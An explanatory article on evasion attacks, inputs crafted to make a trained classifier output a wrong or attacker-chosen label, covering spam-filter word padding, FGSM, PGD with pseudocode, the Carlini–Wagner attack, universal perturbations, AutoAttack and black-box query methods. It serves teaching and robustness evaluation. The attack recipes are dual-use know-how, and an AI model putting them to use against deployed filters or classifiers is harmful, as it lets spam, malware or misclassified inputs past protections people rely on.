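# Evasion attacks: inputs crafted to make a model give the label an attacker chooses

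## What an evasion attack is

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes only the input to a trained machine-learning model to make it give a wrong output. The attacker does not alter the training data, the program code or the weights (the numbers set in the model during training). For example, a spammer might pad a message with harmless words until a filter lets it through. An attacker might also change the pixels of a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier returns "ostrich" for a picture of something else. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

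Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign each input one label from a fixed set. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in an email. With k labels, the classifier computes scores s₁(x), …, sₖ(x), and its output f(x) is the label with the highest score. The inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score make up the decision boundary, and moving an input across it changes the label.

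Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on an example. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, either to raise the loss on the correct label or to lower the loss on some other label.

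### A spam filter worked by hand

A classifier with only two labels needs only one score. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write the score of a linear classifier as g(x) = w·x + b. The classifier multiplies each feature of the input x by its weight in w, sums the products, and adds a constant b, the bias. A negative score means "legitimate" and any other score means "malicious", so the decision boundary is where the score is zero.

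In a toy example, a spam filter has a bias of −1.0. A spammer adds three words from ordinary office mail to a message that contains "free" and "winner".

| Term | Contribution | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| bias | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| "free" | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| "winner" | +1.5 | 2.5 (spam) |
| "meeting" | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| "invoice" | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| "regards" | −0.7 | −0.2 (passes) |

The sales pitch is unchanged. The filter adds up evidence from words without considering their position or their relation to the rest of the message, so a few irrelevant words can outweigh the ones that indicate spam. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, also noted that the Bayesian spam filters of the day, which estimated the probability of spam from word frequencies, accepted a "hammy" word (one typical of legitimate mail) "no matter where it appears".

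According to *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003), the only two ways past such a filter are to add good words and to use fewer bad ones. In the toy filter, the second way takes two changes instead of three. Misspelling "free" so that the filter no longer recognises it lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, and misspelling "winner" as well lowers it to −1.0. No single change is enough, because the largest weight available is 2.0 and the message starts at 2.5.

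With a score of −0.2, the padded message only just evades the filter. Biggio and colleagues point out that slightly shifting the threshold defeats an attack that barely crosses the boundary. A filter that flagged everything above −0.5 would catch the padded message again, but it would also flag any legitimate mail that scores in that range. A careful attacker therefore goes as far past the boundary as the permitted changes allow.

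### The attacker's problem

Let x be an input with correct label y, and let t be some other label. In a targeted attack the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) = t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

‖δ‖ is the size of the change under a stated distance measure, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The altered input must also be valid. For example, pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and a malicious program must still work. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, so the first condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ y.

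Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but when there are more than two labels, an untargeted attack can succeed without producing the label a targeted attacker wants. A handwritten 3, for example, has nine wrong labels. An untargeted attacker can choose whichever one requires the smallest change to the image, while a targeted attacker may have to keep changing the image through several other wrong labels before reaching the chosen one. For a spam filter, the two kinds of attack are the same, since "legitimate" is the only wrong label a spam message can get.

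Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, express both goals through scores. The untargeted attacker maximises the gap between the best wrong label's score and the correct label's score, and the targeted attacker maximises the lead of the chosen label over its rivals. (They call the two goals "error-generic" and "error-specific", and keep the word "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples. Most later work has not followed them.)

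Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reversed the problem by fixing the target label t and searching for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = t, with every pixel still in its permitted range. This search measures how close an input is to one that the model would give another label. Biggio and Roli argue that this is less informative about security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. For security tests, they prefer to set a limit on the size of the change, let the attacker use all of it, and repeat the test with larger limits.

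### Measuring the size of a change

The literature commonly uses three distances. L0 is the number of entries that differ. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ is the largest single difference. In the toy spam filter, where each word is present (1) or absent (0), the three added words give an L0 distance of 3, an L2 distance of √3 ≈ 1.73 and an L∞ distance of 1.

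The choice of distance affects which changes an attacker can make. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits whose images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Researchers usually scale the pixel values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one black pixel white has size 1 under all three distances. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 has an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L0 size of 784. An L∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the faint change to the whole image but not the single white dot, while an L0 budget of 1 does the opposite. Biggio and Roli write that L2 and L∞ attacks spread a slight blur over the image, whereas attacks under L1 (the sum of all the absolute differences) concentrate on a few pixels and look like grains of salt and pepper.

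These numbers are proxies for what people ultimately care about. In image research, the distance is a rough substitute for whether a person would notice the change. Biggio and colleagues want it to reflect the attacker's effort or cost, which in spam might be the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. A claim that a model resists attack therefore applies only to a particular distance and budget, and a different kind of change may still fool the model.

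### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute exactly how each change to the input changes the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the trained weights. In a "gray-box" attack, the attacker knows more of these than in a black-box attack, but not all of them. For example, the attacker might know that a filter is linear and which words it counts, but not its weights.

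Such an attacker can build a surrogate, a model that imitates the real one, and craft an adversarial example against it in the hope that the example also fools the original. An example that does so is said to transfer. Biggio and colleagues tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker gathered 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector's designers had used for training. The attacker labelled the files by querying the detector, then trained a surrogate on them. The attack succeeded only slightly less often than when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

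Biggio and Roli also doubt that an attacker ever knows nothing. Someone attacking an animal image classifier, for example, knows that its input consists of pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals. White-box attacks require far more knowledge than most real attackers have. Testers use them to learn how a system performs in the worst case, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy also counts adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place, as white-box attacks.

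### Robust accuracy

Testers usually summarise the results of such a test as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack with budget ε flips 570 of those 950. The classifier's ordinary accuracy is 95 per cent and its robust accuracy at ε is 38 per cent. If the testers count only the images that the model originally labelled correctly, the attack success rate is 570 out of 950, or 60 per cent. A targeted attack on the same images would usually have a lower success rate, because it succeeds only when the model gives the label the attacker chose.

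Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy as the attacker's budget grows. A classifier that is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs may lose accuracy faster under attack and become the less accurate of the two.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Biggio and Roli recount an episode that shows how loose this bound can be. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a non-linear detector of malicious PDFs and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. They suggested that the detector was strong because it was non-linear, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues, now including Šrndić and Laskov, then built an attack that followed the slope of the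 score function itself. It also got past non-linear detectors, which showed that they had been weak even when the earlier attack failed.

### Evasion and its neighbours

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion happens at deployment, after training has ended. The attacker's objective is what they call an integrity violation: the system keeps running but produces the outputs the attacker wants. The other possible objectives are to disrupt the service or to extract private information. The only capability the attacker needs is control over the inputs. They define adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change "to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", often with a minimal perturbation. Read strictly, this definition covers only targeted attacks, but they also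 treat untargeted attacks as evasion.

The taxonomy lists evasion under predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers. Its index for generative systems omits evasion and instead lists prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for super intelligence, and adds a separate index for them. The announcement mentions no change to the definition of evasion. Comments close on 18 December 2026, and the 2025 edition remains the reference until a final version appears.

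Three other kinds of failure resemble evasion closely enough to cause confusion.

**Training-data poisoning** changes what the model learns. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* describes how an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the training messages can make the SpamBayes spam filter useless (abstract forwarded to the SpamBayes mailing list by Mason, 2008, in *interesting paper*). The same message can serve both evasion and poisoning if a filter keeps learning from the mail it receives. A spam message stuffed with ordinary words is an evasion attack on the day it arrives. If the user marks it as spam and the filter retrains on it, the filter learns to treat "meeting" and "invoice" as signs of spam and starts filtering out legitimate mail. The two attacks differ in whether the damage comes through the filter's current weights or the ones it learns next.

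In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers computed a universal perturbation, a single small pattern that causes misclassification when added to most images and also works on networks of other designs. Someone who saw only the pattern and the errors could not easily tell a universal perturbation from a backdoor. Universal perturbations count as evasion because the attacker finds the weakness in a model whose training nobody tampered with.

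**Ordinary error** involves no adversary. Szegedy and colleagues compared it with evasion, using a small network trained on MNIST digits. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, computed for that network, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3 per cent of the images. An attacker could exploit those errors by adding noise to many images, checking the network's answers, and submitting only the images it gets wrong. This is evasion, even though it involves no optimisation and each error on its own is an accident, because the attacker chose the input for its failure.

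### Origins

The practice began with spam, outside academia. By August 2003 Graham was already seeing messages designed to get past Bayesian filters, though his own filter still caught over 99.7 per cent of spam. Early the next year Graham-Cumming, the author of a mail filter called POPFile, showed a more systematic method at a conference at MIT. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report that he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. This would now be called a black-box attack, using a second model trained on the first one's mistakes.

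Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested a version that takes less effort against two filters of early 2004. They added random words to one short spam message, an advertisement for spyware removal, making 1,000 variants at each length. With 100 words from a list of common English words, SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate, and with 200 it passed all of them. Words drawn from a whole dictionary worked far less well, and with 100 of them no variant passed. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped only a little, since 735 variants with 100 common words still got through. The other filter, CRM114, caught every variant of both kinds. The experiment was small, with one source message and two filters, but later work repeatedly found the same pattern, that an attack can succeed against one model and fail against another.

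Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, analysed how spammers could evade linear spam filters. In Biggio and Roli's summary of this work, the attacker first alters the words with the largest weights, so that a few changes are enough and the message stays readable. The early countermeasure was to spread the weights more evenly. If no good word in the toy filter had a weight below −0.5, the spammer would need six of them instead of three.

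Biggio and colleagues extended the attack to malicious PDF files and to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input. Their detectors counted the keywords that describe a file's internal structure. An attacker can hardly remove objects from a PDF without breaking it but can easily add new ones, so the researchers allowed only additions. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5 per cent of legitimate files. A linear detector then missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added. As in the spam attack, the method was to keep adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached its cap, then move on to the next. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their scores barely changed far from the boundary and the search had no slope to follow. Evasion became much more frequent once the researchers added a term that drew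 the altered file towards known legitimate files.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon in the same year, without attackers in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network label it as something else. The changes that fooled AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, were almost invisible, though the team had expected the object or its background to be visibly altered. AlexNet labeled a varied set of the changed photographs "ostrich". The team coined the term "adversarial examples" for such images. Many of those they made for one digit-reading network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely separate data.

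## Changing an image's label with the model's gradients

A spammer attacking the toy filter could read each word's effect from its weight. A deep network has no comparable list of pixel effects, because it combines the pixels through many layers and the effect of one pixel depends on the others. An attacker who knows the network's weights can still compute a substitute list, but it is valid for only one image.

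Let L(x, y) be the loss on image x for label y. The gradient ∇L(x, y) holds one number gᵢ for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses backpropagation to work out how each weight affects the loss, and the same procedure, run on to the input, gives the gradient for the pixels. It takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. For a small change δ,

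L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

Suppose an image has three pixels, with gradients 2.0, −0.5 and 0.1, and the attacker may change each by 0.01. The attacker brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the second, which should raise the loss by about 0.01 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.026. With an L0 budget of one pixel, the attacker would change only the first. With an L2 budget, the best change is proportional to the gradient, so the first pixel changes four times as much as the second.

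That attack is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the gradient of L(x, t) and changes the pixels to lower that loss. In both cases the approximation gets worse as the image moves away from x, and the methods below differ largely in how they handle this.

### The L-BFGS search

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change r that produces label t. An optimiser cannot easily work with the condition f(x + r) = t, because the label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition with a loss:

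minimise c‖r‖ + L(x + r, t), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too large, the change is too small to alter the label. If it is too small, the attack works but alters the image more than necessary. The team solved the problem for a series of values of c, looking for the smallest change that still worked. Their solver, L-BFGS, uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. The method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but for a neural network it gives only an approximation.

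The approximation worked on every image and network tested. The average distortion across 64 photographs altered to fool AlexNet was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The method took a lot of computation because each image needed a full optimisation for each value of c.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single gradient. In targeted form, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

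x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction lowers the loss for t. The untargeted form is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)). Both forms are optimal for an L∞ budget if the approximation above is exact. The method is faster than L-BFGS but does not search for the smallest change.

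The best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the network's number scale, the altered photograph looked the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the images with these figures. The attack was untargeted, meaning that it pushed the image away from "panda" without aiming for any particular label.

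On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9 per cent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 per cent, with the deeper network averaging 97.6 per cent confidence in its mistakes. Even at this ε, people read the altered digits without difficulty, because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper.

A short calculation shows how faint changes add up. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Suppose that a linear score gives every input a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, a common budget for images of this size. The sign attack moves each input in the direction of its weight, so each adds 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.000314 to the score and the total shift is

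3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin flip decide whether each input goes up or down by ε. The contributions are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017,

about 55 times less. Random noise would need an amplitude of 1.74 to match the attack, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

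In general, Goodfellow and colleagues write, n inputs with an average weight size of m shift the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. They tested this on a purely linear model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. They took the success of such a crude method on deep networks as evidence that those networks also behave almost linearly.

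### Projected gradient descent

A single large step relies on a gradient that the attacker computed at the original image, and that gradient may be wrong by the time the step ends. Kurakin and colleagues replaced it with several small steps, recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and ran it from random starting points. In targeted form, each step is

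xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ, t))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the nearest permitted one. The whole attack is short:

```
inputs: image x, target t, budget ε, step size α,
        K steps, R restarts

repeat R times:
    z ← x + random noise in [−ε, +ε] for each pixel
    clip z to [0, 1]
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(z, t) for the pixels of z
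        z ← z − α · sign(g)              # step
        clip z to [x − ε, x + ε]         # project
        clip z to [0, 1]                 # stay a valid image
        if the model labels z as t: return z
return "no adversarial example found"
```

For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Four steps in the same direction bring it to 0.531, the edge of the budget. A fifth would take it to 0.539, so the projection puts it back at 0.531. A later gradient may point the other way and move the pixel back toward 0.500. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

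A search like this can stop at a local optimum, a point that no small step improves even though better points exist. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the untargeted attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with nearly the same loss, and there were no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better points, and that a network able to withstand PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on PGD examples, relies on this idea. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would miss. The experiment also compared values of a single loss function, and a high loss does not always mean a wrong label.

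### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the search for the smallest change and rebuilt its parts. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ), where

h(x′) = max(best rival's score − s_t(x′), −κ).

The "best rival" is the label other than t with the highest score. If it scores 7.0 and the target scores 4.5, h is 2.5. With κ = 0, h reaches zero when the two scores tie, and from then on the optimiser can improve the objective only by making the change smaller. A larger κ requires the target's score to exceed the best rival's by a margin, which makes the example more likely to fool other models as well.

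L-BFGS had used the negative-logarithm loss, usually called cross-entropy. The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities, giving label i the probability e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all labels j. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. Attacks using the score difference and attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, with average L2 changes of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three other losses, built directly on probabilities, failed on roughly half the images. The target's probability barely changes near the original image and then climbs steeply near the boundary, so a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large later, when the optimiser should be keeping the change small. The scores change almost linearly between the original and the adversarial image, so one value of c works throughout.

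The attack searches over a variable w for each pixel and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which is always between 0 and 1, so the pixels stay valid. It finds c by 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 steps in each. The L0 and L∞ distances are harder to optimise directly. For L0, Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributes least after each run, until the attack fails. For L∞, they penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

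The L0 and L2 versions changed images by a tenth to a half as much as the best earlier attacks, and all three versions succeeded on every image. They also always succeeded against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5 per cent by making the gradients vanish. The L2 and L∞ versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods, but never took more than a few minutes per image.

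### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

An untargeted attacker can cross whichever boundary is nearest, but a targeted attacker has to reach the chosen label. Carlini and Wagner compared the two kinds of attack on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average L∞ size of the successful changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

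| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

All three attacks could produce some wrong label by changing each pixel by about one brightness step. FGSM almost never produced a chosen label, even when the researchers tried different values of ε, because a larger step doesn't help when its direction is right only near the starting point. Recomputing the gradient mostly solved this, but reaching a chosen label still required larger changes to the image. The difference was clearest in the L0 attack, which had to alter 48 pixels for any wrong label, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely label.

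An attacker who would accept any wrong label may still do better by aiming at particular ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared an untargeted attack, restarted five times, with its targeted version, run once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. The targeted version left a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models trained on photographs. For one of them, it was 35.9 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent under the untargeted attack. Each target sends the search in a different direction, while restarts of the untargeted attack may keep failing for the same reason. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

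### Choosing the loss

Untargeted PGD normally maximises cross-entropy on the correct label, which means minimising that label's probability. But the attack succeeds only if a wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of the same image. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30.3 per cent and the most probable wrong label 20.2 per cent; in the second, they have 34.7 and 57.5 per cent. The first scores better on PGD's objective because its loss is higher (1.20 against 1.06), but the model misclassifies only the second.

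Targeted cross-entropy is less prone to this mistake, because a target label with a probability above one half must be the top label. Carlini and Wagner's score difference avoids it altogether, because its sign shows whether the attack worked.

Another difficulty is scale. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no label, but it drives the probability of the top label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide one score difference by another. In targeted form, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

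(s_t − s_y) / (s₍₁₎ − ½(s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)),

where s₍₁₎, s₍₃₎ and s₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The attacker maximises it, and multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. On one model with very large scores, which was 81.3 per cent accurate on unaltered images, an improved form of PGD using cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.7 per cent. With the targeted DLR loss, it fell to 41.2 per cent.

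### One perturbation for most images

All these attacks compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change v that works on most images. It must stay within the perturbation budget ξ, so that ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and must change the label of at least a chosen share of images.

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. If adding the current v already changes an image's label, it moves to the next image. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back into the budget. It finds each extra change with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. The algorithm keeps passing through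 the samples until v changes the labels of enough of them.

The team computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images for each of six networks, with an L∞ norm of at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. Depending on the network, v changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 images not used to compute it. For GoogLeNet, a v computed from only 500 images, too few to include one from each of the 1,000 categories, still changed over 30 per cent of labels. Shuffling the images used to compute v produced quite different patterns that also worked.

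After the first computation, an attacker can alter a new image by addition alone, without gradients or optimisation, but the change is more visible. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) notes that people can often just perceive a change with a budget of 10 out of 255, or about 4 per cent. The attack is also untargeted, so the attacker does not choose the new label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the altered images mostly ended up under a few "dominant labels", and suspected that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

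### AutoAttack

By 2020 a researcher testing a defence had many attacks to choose from, each with settings to adjust, and a poor choice could make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, an untargeted attack. APGD (Auto-PGD) is a form of PGD that begins with steps of size 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, continuing from the best point so far.
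- **APGD with the targeted DLR loss**, run against nine wrong labels.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, also run against nine wrong labels.
- **Square Attack**, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, never its gradients, and has 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly on its own. One defence kept 89.5 per cent accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0 per cent against APGD with the DLR loss. Another lost no accuracy to FAB, but Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.3 to 20.4 per cent.

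Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had come from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, fell comparatively little, from 47.0 to 44.0 per cent.

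Like any measured robust accuracy, AutoAttack's figure is an upper bound, since a fifth attack may succeed where these four fail. Only a proof can give a lower bound, and most models have none. For one MNIST model, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96 per cent and the model's designers had proved at least 93.32 per cent, so the true value lies between the two. Designers also know the four attacks in advance and can end up with a defence that stops these and little else. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack.

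Later attacks find adversarial images that the set misses on familiar kinds of model. In May 2026 Liu and colleagues published Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an untargeted attack designed to avoid the high-loss failures described above. It first lowers the probability of the correct label. In later stages it lowers the second-highest probability, then the third, and so on, to shift probability to the leading wrong label. On one network, SDM failed on only 20 of the 190 images whose labels the Carlini–Wagner attack could change but PGD could not.

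They then attacked eight models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SDM alone had an average success rate 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's and used 15 to 20 per cent of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM in AutoAttack raised its success rate by 0.41 points. On CIFAR-10, SDM did better than APGD at a budget of 8/255 (58.8 per cent against 57.3 per cent), but APGD was slightly ahead at 16/255 and above. AutoAttack's success rates on these models were therefore already close to what a better gradient attack can achieve. All eight models had been trained on PGD examples, so the result doesn't show that this holds for other kinds of defence.

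## Attacks without access to the model, and attacks on physical objects

PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack use the model's weights to compute gradients, but companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret. An attacker without the weights can compute gradients on a different model, estimate them from the confidence scores the target model returns, or use only the returned labels to search for an input that fools it.

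### Transfer from surrogate models

The surrogate in a transfer attack can be a public model that does a similar job. The attacker runs PGD on it and sends only the finished image to the real model. With several surrogates, each step follows the average of their gradients, which favors changes that work on all of them over changes that exploit a quirk of one. The attack needs no queries, so it also works when the attacker cannot submit test inputs at all, which *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calls the "no-box" setting.

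However, an attack that works on the surrogates may fail on the target. Targeted attacks are the least likely to transfer, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Two models may both misclassify an altered photograph but give it different labels.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the real model returns probabilities, the attacker can compute the loss for any image and measure its slope directly. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

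gᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ, t) − L(x − heᵢ, t)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 for all the others. If h = 0.01 and the two losses are 2.31 and 2.29, the slope is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.0.

This finite-difference method takes two queries per pixel value. Inception v3 accepts images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so a full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen, Zhang and co-workers therefore updated only a small batch of pixel values at a time, starting with those likely to matter most.

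Ilyas and colleagues instead changed every pixel at once, in random patterns. Let P(t | x) be the probability that the model gives to the target label t. Their estimate of its gradient is

g ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σⱼ [P(t | x + σuⱼ) − P(t | x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ.

Each of the n patterns uⱼ holds one random number for every pixel value, and σ sets its strength. The estimate moves towards patterns that raise the target's probability and away from those that lower it. With n = 50, the estimate takes 100 queries. It is much too crude to give the true slope for each pixel, but PGD only needs a direction that leads roughly uphill.

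This attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of 1,000 images against Inception v3, with random target labels and ε = 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 2 per cent of the number the pixel-by-pixel method needs for one full gradient.

Many services return less information. Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, gave scores for at most ten labels per image. The attacker's target label is usually not among those listed for an ordinary photograph, so there is no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues started instead from a picture of the target. Their attack alternates between moving this picture closer to the original photograph, while keeping the target among the listed labels, and raising the target's score again. They used it for the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, whose list of several thousand labels was not published.

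### Searching with labels alone

A decision-based attack uses only the model's top label. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, starts from an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants. It takes a small random step sideways and then a small step towards the original photograph. If the model still gives the attacker's label, the attack keeps the new image; otherwise it tries another step. The image gradually moves along the decision boundary towards the original, but each query shows only whether one random step kept that label.

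Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, get more from these answers by combining them into an estimate of the gradient's direction:

1. Start with an image that has the wrong label. For an untargeted attack, random noise added to the original can provide one.
2. Search the straight line between this image and the original for the boundary, halving the interval each time. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
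3. Submit many copies of the boundary image, each with a small random change. Average the changes, counting those that gave the wrong label as positive and those that gave the correct one as negative. The average points away from the boundary, into the region of the wrong label.
4. Step in that direction, then return to step 2.

HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than earlier decision-based attacks. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, it also succeeds more often than the Boundary Attack and makes smaller changes to the input.

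An earlier method, published by Ilyas and colleagues in 2018, needed more queries. They computed a score for each image by adding random noise to copies of it and checking how often the target label appeared, then used that score in their score-based method. Their results show how much the number of queries depends on what a model reveals. The last column converts queries to dollars using a price they quote from Clarifai, an image-recognition company, which charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

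| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

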